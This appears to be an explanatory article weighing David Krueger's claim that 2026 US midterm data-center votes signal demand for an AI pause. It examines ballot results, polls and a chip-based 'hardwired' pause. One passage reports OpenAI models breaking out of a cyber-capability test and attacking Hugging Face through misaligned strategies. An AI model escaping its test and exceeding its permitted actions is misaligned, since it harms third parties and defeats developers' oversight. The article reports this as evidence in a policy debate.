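# Do US midterm voters want a pause on AI itself? David Krueger's argument and his plan to stop AI through chips

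## What does the article claim, and who wrote it?

An AI pause is a halt to the development of more capable AI models that still lets people use existing ones. A data center moratorium is a temporary ban on new buildings that house AI computers. The two proposals are easy to confuse because AI companies' demand for computing drives the building boom, but a country could adopt either one without the other. Data centers, rather than an AI pause, appeared on local ballots in the US midterm elections of November 3, 2026. Opponents of data center development won 40 of 41 such contests, according to *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026).

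Sixteen days later, the business magazine Fortune published an opinion article by David Krueger, *The midterms weren't really about data centers*. Krueger (2026) interpreted the result as a demand for a pause on AI development itself. He argued that the new Congress should consider one, and that governments can stop AI by controlling the chips it runs on. Fortune's headline accurately describes him as "an AI researcher", but to weigh his argument, readers also need to know that he runs an organization that campaigns for a pause, and that he had called for one well before the election.

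### A researcher and a campaigner

Krueger is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Montreal and a core academic member of Mila, Quebec's AI institute. Krueger's work focuses on reducing the risk of human extinction from AI through technical research, education and outreach, according to the official biography, Mila's *David Scott Krueger*. MATS's *David Krueger*, a profile from a research training program, lists technical topics including how AI systems learn and generalize, how attempts to give them the intended goals fail, and how to interpret what happens inside them. This background gives Krueger some authority on why AI might be dangerous, but polling and chip design are different fields. On chips, Krueger relies on a paper written with a team of 26 researchers from several disciplines.

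Krueger told a Canadian parliamentary committee that his worry about extinction began in 2012, with Geoffrey Hinton's online lectures on deep learning, the method of building AI by adjusting large networks of numbers to fit data. Krueger concluded that this method might produce superintelligence (AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work) within a few decades, and went to Montreal to study under Yoshua Bengio, another pioneer of the field. In 2023 Krueger initiated the Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, which said the world should treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton and Bengio signed it, as did senior people at the companies Krueger now wants to stop, including the president of Anthropic and the chief operating officer of Google DeepMind. Their signatures are evidence that the concern is widespread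 among people who build AI, but not that they support a pause, since the statement did not propose one.

Mattila writes in *Preventing Apocalypse or a Political Power Grab?* that Krueger spent six months helping to set up the UK government's AI Safety Institute, left in early 2024, and has since dismissed many of the methods in use as "silly". Krueger thinks human extinction is more likely than not unless governments change course.

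Krueger explained that estimate to the Canadian committee by first arguing that nobody knows how to control a superintelligent system. Developers do not understand their current models. Existing tests can show that a model is dangerous but not that it is safe, and attempts to instill the right goals work only approximately, when even a small error might be fatal. Krueger put superintelligence about five years away if nothing changes. Even if the companies kept control, Krueger expects AI would replace people throughout society, in political decisions as well as in jobs.

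In November 2025 Krueger launched Evitable, a non-profit named in reply to the view that AI progress is inevitable. The launch post, *AI is not inevitable*, makes a more careful argument than the extinction estimate suggests. Krueger argues there that humans run a large risk of losing control of superhuman AI, without claiming that they definitely will, and that the risk is not worth taking if there is any tolerable way to avoid it. Someone could accept Krueger's whole view of the danger and still reject a pause that turned out to be unworkable, or ruinous in some other way, so the details of the chip plan matter as much as the warnings.

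Manifund's *Evitable*, the organization's appeal for donations, set out a program for 2026 that began with polling, focus groups and other message tests and ended with an effort to make AI prominent before the midterms. Evitable's stated goal was for the elections to work as a "referendum" on whether frontier AI development, meaning work on the most capable models, should continue at all. Krueger interpreted the elections in much that way afterward. He could still be right, since campaigns sometimes succeed, and Evitable had named misleading the public as a danger and promised strict fact-checking in response. But he had hoped for this result before the vote, so his interpretation needs support from people who had no such hope.

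### What happens when someone uses an AI model

The rest of the argument depends on a few technical terms. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot to write a letter to the landlord about a broken boiler.

The request travels over the internet to a **data center**, which OPB's *Data centers are a political issue crossing party lines* (2026) describes as a giant, windowless building filled with servers. Traditional data centers, which predate the AI boom, mainly store data or run cloud services, while AI data centers, as Lawfare explains, house clusters of high-performance computers.

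Those computers contain **AI chips**, processors built to multiply and add many numbers at once, which is most of the arithmetic an AI model requires. Some of the numbers represent the tenant's request. The others are the model's **weights**, which determine what the model does and number many billions in a large model. The chips use the request and the weights to calculate which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come first in the letter, then repeat the calculation for each following piece until the letter is finished. Running a finished model to get an answer is called **inference**. It doesn't change the weights, so the model doesn't become more capable, however many letters it writes.

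**Training** is the computation that first sets the weights or later changes them. In its basic form, a developer runs existing text through the model, such as an old letter containing the words "the boiler has been broken since Monday". At each point the model produces a probability for every possible next word. If it gave "Monday" a low probability, the training program adjusts the weights very slightly to make "Monday" more likely. Repeated over trillions of words, these small adjustments produce a model that can write a new letter. Further rounds of training then adjust the weights toward answers that score well with human raters or automatic checks.

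Both activities use **compute**, the amount of calculation available or spent, which engineers count in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb is that inference takes about 2 FLOP per weight for each piece of a word the model produces, and training takes about 6 FLOP per weight for each piece of training text. As an illustration, a model with 100 billion weights would need 2 × 100 billion × 400, or 80 trillion FLOP, to write a letter 400 pieces long. Training the same model on 10 trillion pieces of text would take 6 × 100 billion × 10 trillion, or 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, as much as writing 75 billion letters. A chip that performs a quadrillion operations a second, roughly the top speed of Nvidia's H100, could finish the letter in under a tenth of a second but would need about 190 years for the training, so developers link thousands of chips together.

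By the same arithmetic, a service that wrote a billion such boiler letters a day would use as much compute in 75 days as the original training did. Companies with many users therefore own very large stocks of chips for inference, and most of today's AI chips can also be used to train more capable models.

The natural way to design a pause is to restrict training but allow inference, and Krueger is not alone in proposing this. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could keep the ability to restrain AI, proposes rules that would prohibit certain training and gather large clusters of chips into monitored data centers. Inference on existing systems would remain legal, so people could keep using current chatbots while work on their successors stopped.

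### The argument in six steps

Krueger does not number the steps, but the article's reasoning runs as follows.

1. **Voters rejected data centers.** Besides the ballot measures, Krueger points to two governors. Greg Abbott of Texas, a Republican, lost to the Democrat Gina Hinojosa, who campaigned on an immediate moratorium on data center construction. Kelly Ayotte of New Hampshire took up the call for a moratorium and won reelection.
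2. **Behind the vote lies a wish to pause AI itself.** Here the evidence is a set of opinion polls, including one in which 70 percent of Democrats supported American companies pausing on their own until Congress acts.
3. **Congress should therefore enact a pause.** Krueger wants it to begin immediately, to have no fixed end and to apply internationally.
4. **A data center moratorium is not enough.** AI development drives the building boom, so a ban on new buildings addresses a consequence of it.
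5. **Chips are the thing to control.** AI progress depends on investment in extremely sophisticated physical devices. Governments could halt production of chips that can train models and have manufacturers build "inference-only" chips instead, which would run approved models and do nothing else. Krueger and the paper's other authors call this a "hardwired" pause.
6. **The plan requires neither trust in China nor serious harm to the US economy.** Krueger states that governments could locate and control more than 99.9 percent of existing chips, and that making new ones in secret would be extremely difficult.

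The article's headline depends on the move from the first step to the second, and observers disagree about it. Brookings' *Data center backlash signals a fight over AI power* describes data centers as a "proxy" for what citizens think of AI, because they are its most visible part. This is close to Krueger's view, though Brookings does not campaign for a pause. But a Washington Post reporter interviewed in PBS's *How data centers became a major issue in the midterms* said that voters' biggest concern about data centers was the environment, with energy prices also prominent. Someone who votes against a data center because of the water supply has not expressed an opinion on AI training. Mills also quotes a Republican pollster who found that AI mattered little to how people voted, ranking at the very bottom of the list of what drove votes, at one percent. Even voters who oppose data centers because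 they are uneasy about AI may not want to stop its development.

The third step does not follow from the second alone. Majorities want many things that Congress would be unwise to enact, and Krueger's own reasons for a pause come from the danger of superintelligence, which does not depend on what voters want. He cites the elections as evidence that a pause has become politically possible. Krueger recalls that in September 2026 many people dismissed a bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar as a messaging exercise. According to Euronews' *A gamble with our lives* (2026), the bill would outlaw superintelligence permanently and pause other advanced development until a new regulator sets safety rules. Krueger now thinks that by the time the new Congress meets in 2027, the debate may be about how to pause rather than whether to.

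Krueger also argues for urgency, citing a "growing cybersecurity crisis" and a warning from experts that a similar crisis in biosecurity could follow. The phrase about cybersecurity carries six links, and two of the incidents behind them differ greatly in how well they support his case. In July, OpenAI was testing how well its models could exploit vulnerable software when the models broke out of the test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets (Booth, 2026, *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*). The breach was serious, though its immediate consequences were limited. In *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models*, OpenAI ranks it as the most severe activity of its kind that it has identified from its models, and says the models resorted to misaligned strategies, meaning ones their developers did not intend, to solve hard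 tasks. This is direct evidence for the kind of danger Krueger has in mind. The second incident, an October 26 attack on the University of New Mexico's health system, is much weaker evidence. The system turned ambulances away for about two hours and suspended outpatient surgeries and appointments for the rest of the day (Greig, 2026, *University of New Mexico hospital diverts ambulances after cyberattack*). Greig's follow-up, *University of New Mexico restores hospital systems, urges no contact with hackers*, reported that all facilities were working again by that Wednesday, that the university had paid no ransom, and that a ransomware gang had claimed the attack. Criminals were extorting hospitals long before they had capable AI, and Krueger does not explain what part AI played in this case. Without that link, the attack supports better hospital security more than a halt to training.

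The last three steps do not depend on the elections. The chip plan could be sound even if the polls were misleading, and voters could still want a pause by some other means if the plan failed. This part of Krueger's thinking has also changed the most. The remedy in the launch post for Evitable was to get rid of advanced AI chips and the factories that make them. Krueger repeated it to the Canadian committee, saying the cost was worth paying if necessary but that there might be cheaper ways. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, called on AI companies to slow down. Krueger welcomed the call but told Vennavally-Rao (2026), in *Human extinction ‘just a matter of time’*, that such plans did not go far enough or fast enough. His goal has not softened, but the hardwired pause is a less destructive way to reach it, since factories would go on making chips and people would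 go on using AI. It does require someone to build a chip that runs a model well and cannot be made to train one, an engineering problem that scrapping the chips would have avoided.

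## What did voters decide about data centers in November 2026?

The local contests that Krueger cites concerned buildings and land. In Wilmington, Ohio, for example, the city council rezoned four rural parcels for a $6 billion data center. Residents needed 1,122 valid signatures to challenge the decision and filed 1,529, according to Ballotpedia's *Data center-related ballot measures, 2026*. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry, 2026) reports that voters still rejected all four rezonings, by about 80 percent.

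### The local measures

According to Mills, the industry lost 40 contests. Voters approved 27 measures restricting or opposing data centers and rejected 13 proposals that would have helped construction. CNBC also counted 41 measures in 10 states, as quoted in Political Wire's *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026). Lundry, who built an online tracker of the measures, counted 47, of which 46 went against development, an equally lopsided result. Mills and Lundry both counted 13 rejected proposals to allow building, so Lundry's six extra measures are probably restrictions that others left out as borderline. The tracker, Redbud Consulting's *Data Centers on the Ballot* (2026), includes rules requiring voter approval for projects if the rules were meant to stop a data center.

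Ohio had 21 of the measures and Illinois seven, according to Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*. Some Ohio towns, including Defiance and Sunbury, banned data centers that use more than 25 megawatts, roughly the average demand of 20,000 American homes. Others, such as Urbana and Piqua, banned them outright. Lundry sorted all 47 measures by kind and averaged the vote for the side that wanted to restrict data centers:

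| Kind of measure | Number | Average vote to restrict |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory votes on whether to have data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Votes on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Bans on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratoriums and pauses, all in Maine | 7 | 74% |
| Bans above a size or power limit, mostly 25 megawatts | 14 | 71% |
| Rules of procedure that do not mention data centers | 5 | 51% |
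| Conditions on a data center seeking a tax break | 1 | 87% |

The median vote to restrict data centers was about 77 percent. Larger places voted much as small ones did. In Alhambra, a California city of 80,000, for example, 83 percent voted to lock in a ban, with some ballots still to count.

Harwood, North Dakota, was the exception. About three quarters of the 430 people who voted rejected a rule requiring an outside review and a public hearing for large industrial projects. The rule covered other developments as well as data centers, so some of those voters may simply have disliked the extra procedure. Similar rules passed narrowly elsewhere. In Grove City, Ohio, 55 percent voted to require public votes on big developments. Lundry concludes that voters reject a data center they can picture but are more evenly divided over a procedure.

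The 47 contests were all in towns where somebody had cared enough to force a vote, and they drew only about 260,000 votes in total. A ban could also face no organized opposition, as in an earlier 2026 vote reported by Governing, where the developer had already withdrawn and nobody formally campaigned against the measure. But opposition to data centers extends well beyond these towns. In the CBS News exit poll, which Lundry also reports, 76 percent of voters nationally opposed a data center in their own community, including 87 percent of Democrats and 62 percent of Republicans.

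### Texas and New Hampshire

The two governors Krueger cites are weaker evidence than the ballot measures, because in both states both nominees supported some kind of pause on construction. On the eve of the election, the technology news outlet The Information found that 21 of the 36 races for governor had at least one major-party nominee who backed a data center moratorium. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, summarizes the count and lists five states where both nominees backed one: Michigan, New Hampshire, Ohio, Oregon and Texas.

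In Texas, Greg Abbott courted the industry until August, when he halted new environmental permits and grid connections for large data centers. His opponent, Gina Hinojosa, called this an election-year stunt and wanted a broader pause. *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires* (Curi, 2026) reports that she promised to keep a moratorium in place until the state passed laws on water, electricity, air and property rights. None of those subjects concerns how capable AI models become. A Texan who wanted new data centers paused could have voted for either candidate, though one who doubted Abbott's sincerity had a reason to prefer Hinojosa.

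Hinojosa's victory was still remarkable. Abbott had won three terms, each by double digits, as Minevich (2026) notes in *What the midterm results actually mean for the future of AI*. But other Texas Democrats also won. James Talarico took a Senate seat, and the party won the office of agriculture commissioner for the first time in 40 years, according to Ruddock (2026) in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost*. Both candidates criticized data centers, so their wins do not rule out that the issue had an effect, but they make it hard to attribute Hinojosa's victory to her moratorium in particular.

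In New Hampshire, Republican incumbent Kelly Ayotte took up the idea of a moratorium but said she would need the state budget the following July to carry it out. Her opponent promised an executive order on the first day in office. Ayotte won, even though voters who mainly wanted to stop construction quickly had a reason to vote against her. The moratorium may have protected her in a bad year for Republicans.

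The word "moratorium" also covered very different policies, as Parekh describes. The proposed pauses ran from 45 days to three years. New York's applied only to sites above 50 megawatts, so it stopped the giant campuses used to train the most capable models but let smaller projects continue. In Ohio, the Democrat Amy Acton, who won, proposed a "conditional moratorium" under which the state would approve data centers that met labor and location standards. A candidate could endorse a policy like Acton's and still expect much construction to continue.

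### What the campaign money bought

AI companies and their critics also tried to influence the election through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited sums on campaigns as long as they do not coordinate with the candidates. Super PACs focused on AI spent $72.3 million, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Groups that favor lighter regulation spent $27.9 million of that, and groups that want stricter safety rules or less industry influence over politics spent the remaining $44.4 million.

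The largest network on the industry's side, Leading the Future, received $25 million each from the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and the same from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Anna Brockman. It lost the three competitive races that Gage lists, in South Carolina, Montana and North Carolina. In South Carolina it backed the Republican senator Darline Graham, whose opponent ran ads calling her "Data Center Darline".

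On the safety side, the Public First network, whose nonprofit arm received $40 million from Anthropic, supported candidates of both parties. The Democrats it supported won, but most of the Republicans lost. Two other groups, which attack the political influence of AI money, opposed ten candidates between them, and all ten lost. Gage warns that most of the ten were Republicans in a year when Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, so it is hard to separate the effect of the money from the swing toward Democrats.

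In Florida's 25th district, Leading the Future supported the Democrat, Jared Moskowitz, and Public First supported the Republican, Scott Singer. Moskowitz won. One district proves little, but together with Public First's split record, it suggests that a candidate's party predicted the result better than which side of the AI debate had paid for the advertisements.

The same problem affects a finding in Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026), which rated members of Congress from AI skeptic to AI "booster". Of the 15 House Republicans then known to have lost, 13 were boosters. This means little without the share of boosters among Republicans who kept their seats, because if most House Republicans were boosters, most of the losers would be too.

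### How much did data centers weigh in the vote?

A person can hold a firm opinion on an issue and still base their vote on something else. Pollsters call how much an issue affects someone's vote its salience, and measurements of the salience of data centers seem at first to contradict each other.

Republican pollster Brent Buchanan, founder of the firm Cygnal, presented a figure at the low end, one percent for AI, at a Newsweek webinar on November 10. Mills's report of the event doesn't give the sample size or exact wording, but Buchanan called AI "the bottom option," which implies that people chose from a list. A better documented survey by the polling firm TrueDot also found a low figure. It asked 1,952 registered voters in late October for the most important issue in their vote, and three percent named data centers, which ranked 14th of 15 issues. OpenAI paid for that survey and had an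 interest in a low number.

The high estimate comes from the NBC News exit poll, in which 56 percent of voters said that AI and data centers were a major or crucial factor in their choice of candidate for Congress. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) bases its headline on exit polling of this kind. But voters could give that answer about as many issues as they liked. Lundry notes that 90 percent said the same of government corruption, 89 percent of the cost of living and 74 percent of the war in Iran. A voter who gave that answer for all four issues would be counted in the 56 percent but could still name the cost of living when TrueDot asked for a single issue.

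TrueDot also tested how much the wording mattered by splitting its sample at random. It asked one half how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and asked only those who said yes how much. In that half, 33 percent of all respondents reported an influence. The groups differed only by chance, so most of the 24-point gap must come from the questions. People readily say an issue had some influence when they aren't first asked whether it had any.

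How Republicans voted fits the lower estimates. Most of them opposed a data center in their area but still voted predominantly for Republican candidates, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). Data centers probably mattered to a sizable minority, which could be enough to decide a close race, but few people seem to have made them their top issue.

When asked which industries the Democrats should crack down on, Buchanan's respondents placed AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. This is compatible with the one percent, since people can want action on an industry without choosing a candidate on that basis. Wanting a crackdown on AI companies also doesn't necessarily mean wanting a pause on AI, just as wanting a crackdown on drug companies doesn't mean wanting to halt drug development.

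### Rival explanations

A general swing to the Democrats explains much of how candidates fared. Franzen (2026) reports in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* that the party won both houses of Congress and took a Kansas Senate seat for the first time since 1932. In *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, published in the AI newsletter Transformer, Hashim (2026) writes that this was not "the AI election" and that AI seems to have decided people's votes only in some local contests. Hashim still expects the result to make strong AI legislation much more likely. Gardner (2026), in *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI*, a post for the libertarian Cato Institute, also treats AI's role in voters' decisions separately from the election's effect on policy. Krueger could therefore be right that Congress is now more open to a pause even if he is wrong about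 why people voted the way they did.

But the swing cannot explain the local measures. Nathaniel Persily, a Stanford law professor who spoke at the same webinar as Buchanan, saw little difference between Democrats and Republicans in the places that voted for restrictions. Local costs explain these votes better. When TrueDot asked what worried people about data centers, 23 percent named higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the grid and 13 percent water use. *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message* (Betz, 2026) reports concern about energy bills and land use. *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) reports anger about utility costs and pollution. Lundry calls the midterms an "affordability election" and data centers the part of it that voters could see.

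Lundry also reports a poll that bears on this more directly, though it covered only New Jersey. Stockton University asked voters there about data centers in the country as a whole, in their state and in their own town. They split evenly on data centers nationwide, with 40 percent in favor and 40 percent opposed, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town. If voters were objecting to the AI that data centers make possible, distance should matter little, because a model trained in Texas is as capable and as dangerous for someone in New Jersey as one trained next door. Electricity bills, noise and the loss of farmland do depend on distance. The 25-point rise in opposition is hard to explain without these local concerns, though the 40 percent who opposed data centers nationwide may have broader ones.

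Some of that unease is about who holds power. Mansoor (2026), in *Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway*, describes voters fighting back against "tech oligarchs". An organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans saw the same people closing their schools and giving billions to data centers. In TrueDot's survey, 28 percent said their vote was affected by politicians not listening, while 23 percent cited the data centers themselves. But the hostility had limits, as a proposed wealth tax on Californian billionaires appeared to be heading for defeat the same day, although it faced a well-funded campaign and opposition from prominent Democrats. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026), in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, argue that people did not vote solely on AI, but that it probably touched on the worries about the economy, corruption and wealthy interests that did decide votes.

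There is also some support for Krueger's explanation that voters were revolting against AI itself. Even in a survey that OpenAI paid for, 15 percent worried most about harms from AI. Persily thought that anxiety about the technology colored how people saw the buildings, and participants in Buchanan's focus groups called data centers "soulless" places where "nobody actually works". But people who saw the vote as a verdict on AI disagreed about what that verdict was. Brad Carson, who co-founded a group that campaigns for AI regulation and also speaks for Public First, told Curi that voters "want rules for AI and data centers". The Democratic congresswoman Lori Trahan draws much the same lesson in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them* (Trahan, 2026). Wanting rules is different from wanting a pause, because AI companies could go on training more capable models under many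 kinds of rules.

### What a vote on a building can show

Election results alone don't show how many voters want AI development paused, because a resident who fears human extinction and one who uses a chatbot every day but dislikes the noise of cooling fans can both vote to restrict a data center. Suppose that a share *p* of a town's voters want a pause and all of them vote to restrict data centers, and that a share *r* of the remaining voters do the same for local reasons. The vote to restrict is then *p* + *r*(1 − *p*). To produce the median result of 77 percent, *p* must be 54 percent if *r* is 50 percent, 23 percent if *r* is 70 percent, and zero if *r* is 77 percent.

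A local ban is also a poor way to slow AI. Companies could move to states with fewer restrictions, a possibility that Mathis (2026) quotes from Politico in *Is AI on defense after the midterms?*. The ban would still spare the town noise and construction, so it would satisfy voters with local complaints even if it didn't stop AI.

A better poll would test one motive at a time. A pollster could describe the same building to several random groups, telling one that it will train AI models, another that it will store hospital records, and a third that the owner will pay for all the new power lines, so household bills won't change. If opposition were much lower in the third group than in the first, but hardly lower in the second, bills would be the main motive. The reverse result would favor Krueger's argument. In Buchanan's focus groups, hearing that data centers also support Netflix and satellite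 navigation did little to win over some participants, which is weak evidence that they objected to more than AI.

The races for governor in Iowa and Maryland could also help. In both states the Republican nominee backed a moratorium and the Democrat did not, so the issue would have favored the Republican while the national swing favored the Democrat. If the Republican did better there than in otherwise similar states, the moratorium would be a plausible reason. Even that would only show that people vote on data centers. Learning what they think about AI development requires asking them about it, as pollsters did several times in the months before the election.

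## Do polls show that Americans want AI development paused?

Krueger writes that Americans "of all political stripes" now favor a pause on AI development. In polls, most people in both parties want AI to develop more slowly or under stricter rules. Support for stopping varies far more, from 21 to 68 percent across the 2026 polls, and much of the difference comes from which other answers the pollster offered.

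### The three polls behind the article

The best documented poll that Krueger cites is one Politico published on September 16, 2026. Public First, a London polling firm (not the American campaign network of the same name), questioned 2,064 adults online on September 13–15, according to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026). Asked to choose between two positions, 48 percent said that AI is already "good enough" and that development should pause to reduce the risks, while 31 percent said that development should continue because advanced AI could bring significant benefits. The remaining 21 percent took neither side.

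A lead of 17 points is well outside sampling error, but 48 percent is a plurality, just short of a majority. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that Kamala Harris voters in the 2024 presidential election preferred a pause by 58 to 28 percent, while Donald Trump voters preferred it by 44 to 40. If Trump voters made up a third of the sample, the sampling error on a lead within that group would be about seven points, so a four-point lead is compatible with an even split.

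Krueger's evidence that Americans in general favor a pause is a Wall Street Journal poll from September 2026. His article links to the results but doesn't quote the question, give any percentages, name the pollster or describe the sample, so the claim rests on his summary of the poll.

The same is true of the poll in CNBC's report of October 24. Krueger writes that most Americans, including 70 percent of Democrats, support American AI companies pausing unilaterally until Congress acts. The article gives no overall percentage and no figure for Republicans. If Democrats were a third of the sample, their support would contribute about 23 points to the total, and a bare majority would need support from only about 40 percent of everyone else. Both of Krueger's claims could therefore be true even if most Republicans opposed the idea.

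The pause in the poll would also last only "until Congress acts", while the policy Krueger wants has no fixed end. A voter who mainly wants Congress to write rules could support a pause by the companies to hurry Congress along, and expect training to resume once the rules were in place. Krueger introduces the finding with "Despite competition from Chinese AI", but does not say whether the question mentioned China. If it did not, respondents may not have been thinking about that competition.

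### Too fast, slower or stopped

Many more polls ask about the pace of AI than about a pause. The most careful recent one comes from the AP-NORC Center, a partnership between the Associated Press and the research organization NORC at the University of Chicago. The center interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, 2026, from a panel that NORC recruits by random sampling, whereas many online polls rely on volunteers. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports that 64 percent described the pace of AI development as "too fast", 27 percent as "about right" and 8 percent as "too slow".

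*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans chose "too fast." The margin of error was 2.9 points for the whole sample and would be about five points for a group a third that size, so Republicans who think AI is moving too fast may be only a bare majority of their party. Still, very few Americans want it to go faster.

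None of these respondents gave an opinion on a pause. People who think AI development is moving too fast may want to slow it down or to stop it. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), released on September 30, distinguished between the two by offering four options for what US companies should do. Thirty percent of respondents said companies should stop developing powerful AI systems until their safety can be evaluated, and 47 percent said they should slow down. The other 23 percent chose one of the two remaining options or gave no opinion. CBS News reached the same conclusion earlier that month in the headline of *Will AI harm humans?*, which states that Americans want to slow development "but not stop it".

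Quinnipiac's 30 percent and Politico's 48 percent may differ because Politico offered no middle position. People who wanted AI to advance more slowly had to choose between a pause and carrying on, or decline to choose. If 18 points of the 47 percent who wanted slower progress in Quinnipiac's poll had gone to a pause, the two polls would agree. On that reading, about three in ten Americans want a stop most, and another two in ten would accept one if the only alternative were to continue as now. The polls used different samples and wording, so this comparison is rough, but it fits both results better than a majority that wants a pause above all else.

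### What happens when there is a third choice

Data for Progress, a progressive polling firm, found the highest support for a pause. In September it asked more than 1,300 likely voters about the Sanders-Casar bill, which includes a temporary pause and a permanent ban on superintelligence. The progressive news site Common Dreams reports that 68 percent supported the proposal and 25 percent opposed it. Support was 72 percent among Democrats, 70 percent among independents and 63 percent among Republicans. Among polls with published party figures, this one best supports Krueger's claim.

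The poll has two limitations. Its question combined two policies, so someone who wanted only to ban superintelligence had to support the pause as well or reject both. It also offered a choice only between the bill and nothing, so respondents could not say they preferred a different law.

Support for a pause can depend heavily on the alternative offered. AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters on June 10–11, included the option of a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe. This is very nearly an AI pause, since today's systems could stay in use. Respondents preferred the ban to no regulation by 63 to 17 percent, but preferred mandatory safety and security standards to the ban by 66 to 21 percent. Sixty-four percent of Democrats and 69 percent of Republicans chose standards over the ban.

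Support for banning local data centers shifted less in the same survey. It was 57 percent when the alternative was a data center with no AI rules, and 38 percent when the alternative came with safety rules and job protections. Some people who vote against a data center may therefore be objecting to the lack of rules on AI.

Krueger has a reasonable answer to the institute's result. The standards in the question included guardrails that would prevent people from making biological weapons with AI and prevent AI from evading human control. People who are offered rules that work have little reason to choose a ban. But if no test can show that a model is safe, as Krueger argues, nobody knows how to write such rules. In the same survey, 82 percent agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control over it. If Krueger is right that companies cannot demonstrate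 this, those respondents ought to support at least a halt to work on superintelligence.

The poll measures what voters want, but that inference also needs a premise about the technology. A respondent who expects companies to learn to control AI as they develop it could agree with the statement and still see no need for a pause today. The majority was smaller when a different survey asked about superintelligence without the condition about control. Mousicos (2026) reports in *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week* that just over half of voters opposed companies building it.

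### Falling behind China

Most respondents seem willing to accept slower AI development in exchange for safety rules. Gallup asked in 2025 whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if that meant developing AI more slowly. About 80 percent said yes, including 88 percent of Democrats and 79 percent of Republicans, while 9 percent preferred to develop AI as quickly as possible. In a 2026 Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent wanted to require companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

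Most of Gallup's respondents also wanted the United States to have the lead, which is compatible with wanting slower development. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) describes a Fox News poll that combined speed and competition in one question. Eight in ten registered voters preferred a careful approach that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid progress to stay ahead of countries like China. But the careful option did not mention that China might then pull ahead, so people could choose it while believing that a careful country can also win.

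In a Politico poll, 63 percent of respondents saw at least a moderate chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity. But when asked directly whether it was acceptable to slow down and potentially fall behind to reduce that risk, respondents split, Goddard (2026) reports in *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations*. Trump voters in particular prioritized keeping a lead over other countries.

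The AP-NORC results suggest why people might be torn. About eight in ten adults thought it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, while slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China. But respondents rated each goal separately, so the poll does not show which one they would give up if they had to choose.

Krueger can fairly reply that he proposes an international pause, under which no country would have to fall behind. None of the poll questions described so far was about that proposal. The closest was the AI Policy Institute's question about coordinating with allies on AI standards, which would not bind China. In that poll, 55 percent supported coordinating and 26 percent opposed it.

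The table lists the main poll questions, from those only about pace to those about what people would give up.

| What the question asks about | Poll | Source | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing "too fast" | AP-NORC, Sept. 2026 | Labow | 64% too fast; Democrats 76%, Republicans 54% |
| Four options, including "slow down" and "stop" | Quinnipiac, Sept. 2026 | Quinnipiac University Poll | 47% slow down, 30% stop until safety can be evaluated |
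| A pause or continued development | Politico, Sept. 2026 | The Express Tribune | 48% pause, 31% continue; for a pause, Harris voters 58%, Trump voters 44% |
| A pause, in words the article does not quote | Wall Street Journal, Sept. 2026 | Krueger | "Favored by Americans", with no figure |
| A pause plus a permanent ban on superintelligence | Data for Progress, Sept. 2026 | Common Dreams | 68% support, 25% oppose; Democrats 72%, Republicans 63% |
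| A temporary ban or no regulation | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 63% ban, 17% no regulation |
| A temporary ban or mandatory standards | AI Policy Institute, June 2026 | AI Policy Institute | 21% ban, 66% standards |
| A pause by US companies "until Congress acts" | CNBC report, Oct. 2026 | Krueger | "Most Americans"; Democrats 70% |
| Safety rules even if AI develops more slowly | Gallup, 2025 | Gallup | About 80% keep the rules, 9% go as fast as possible |
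| Care, or speed to stay ahead of countries like China | Fox News, Dec. 2025 | Balara | About 80% care, 20% speed |
| Slowing down even if the US may fall behind | Politico, Sept. 2026 | Goddard | Split |

Krueger does not quote the wording of two of these questions. None of the others is about whether the United States should pause even if China continues. Politico's question about falling behind comes closest, but it was about slowing down, a milder step than pausing.

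### How firm are the answers?

Some people tend to agree with almost anything an interviewer proposes, whether from politeness or to finish sooner. This could inflate support for the Sanders-Casar bill, because one of the two answers to that question amounted to "yes". It should hardly affect the Politico, Quinnipiac and AP-NORC questions, which asked respondents to pick one of several positions. Only a large effect would change the result for the bill, though. If one respondent in ten supported it only out of a habit of agreeing, 58 percent would still be in favor.

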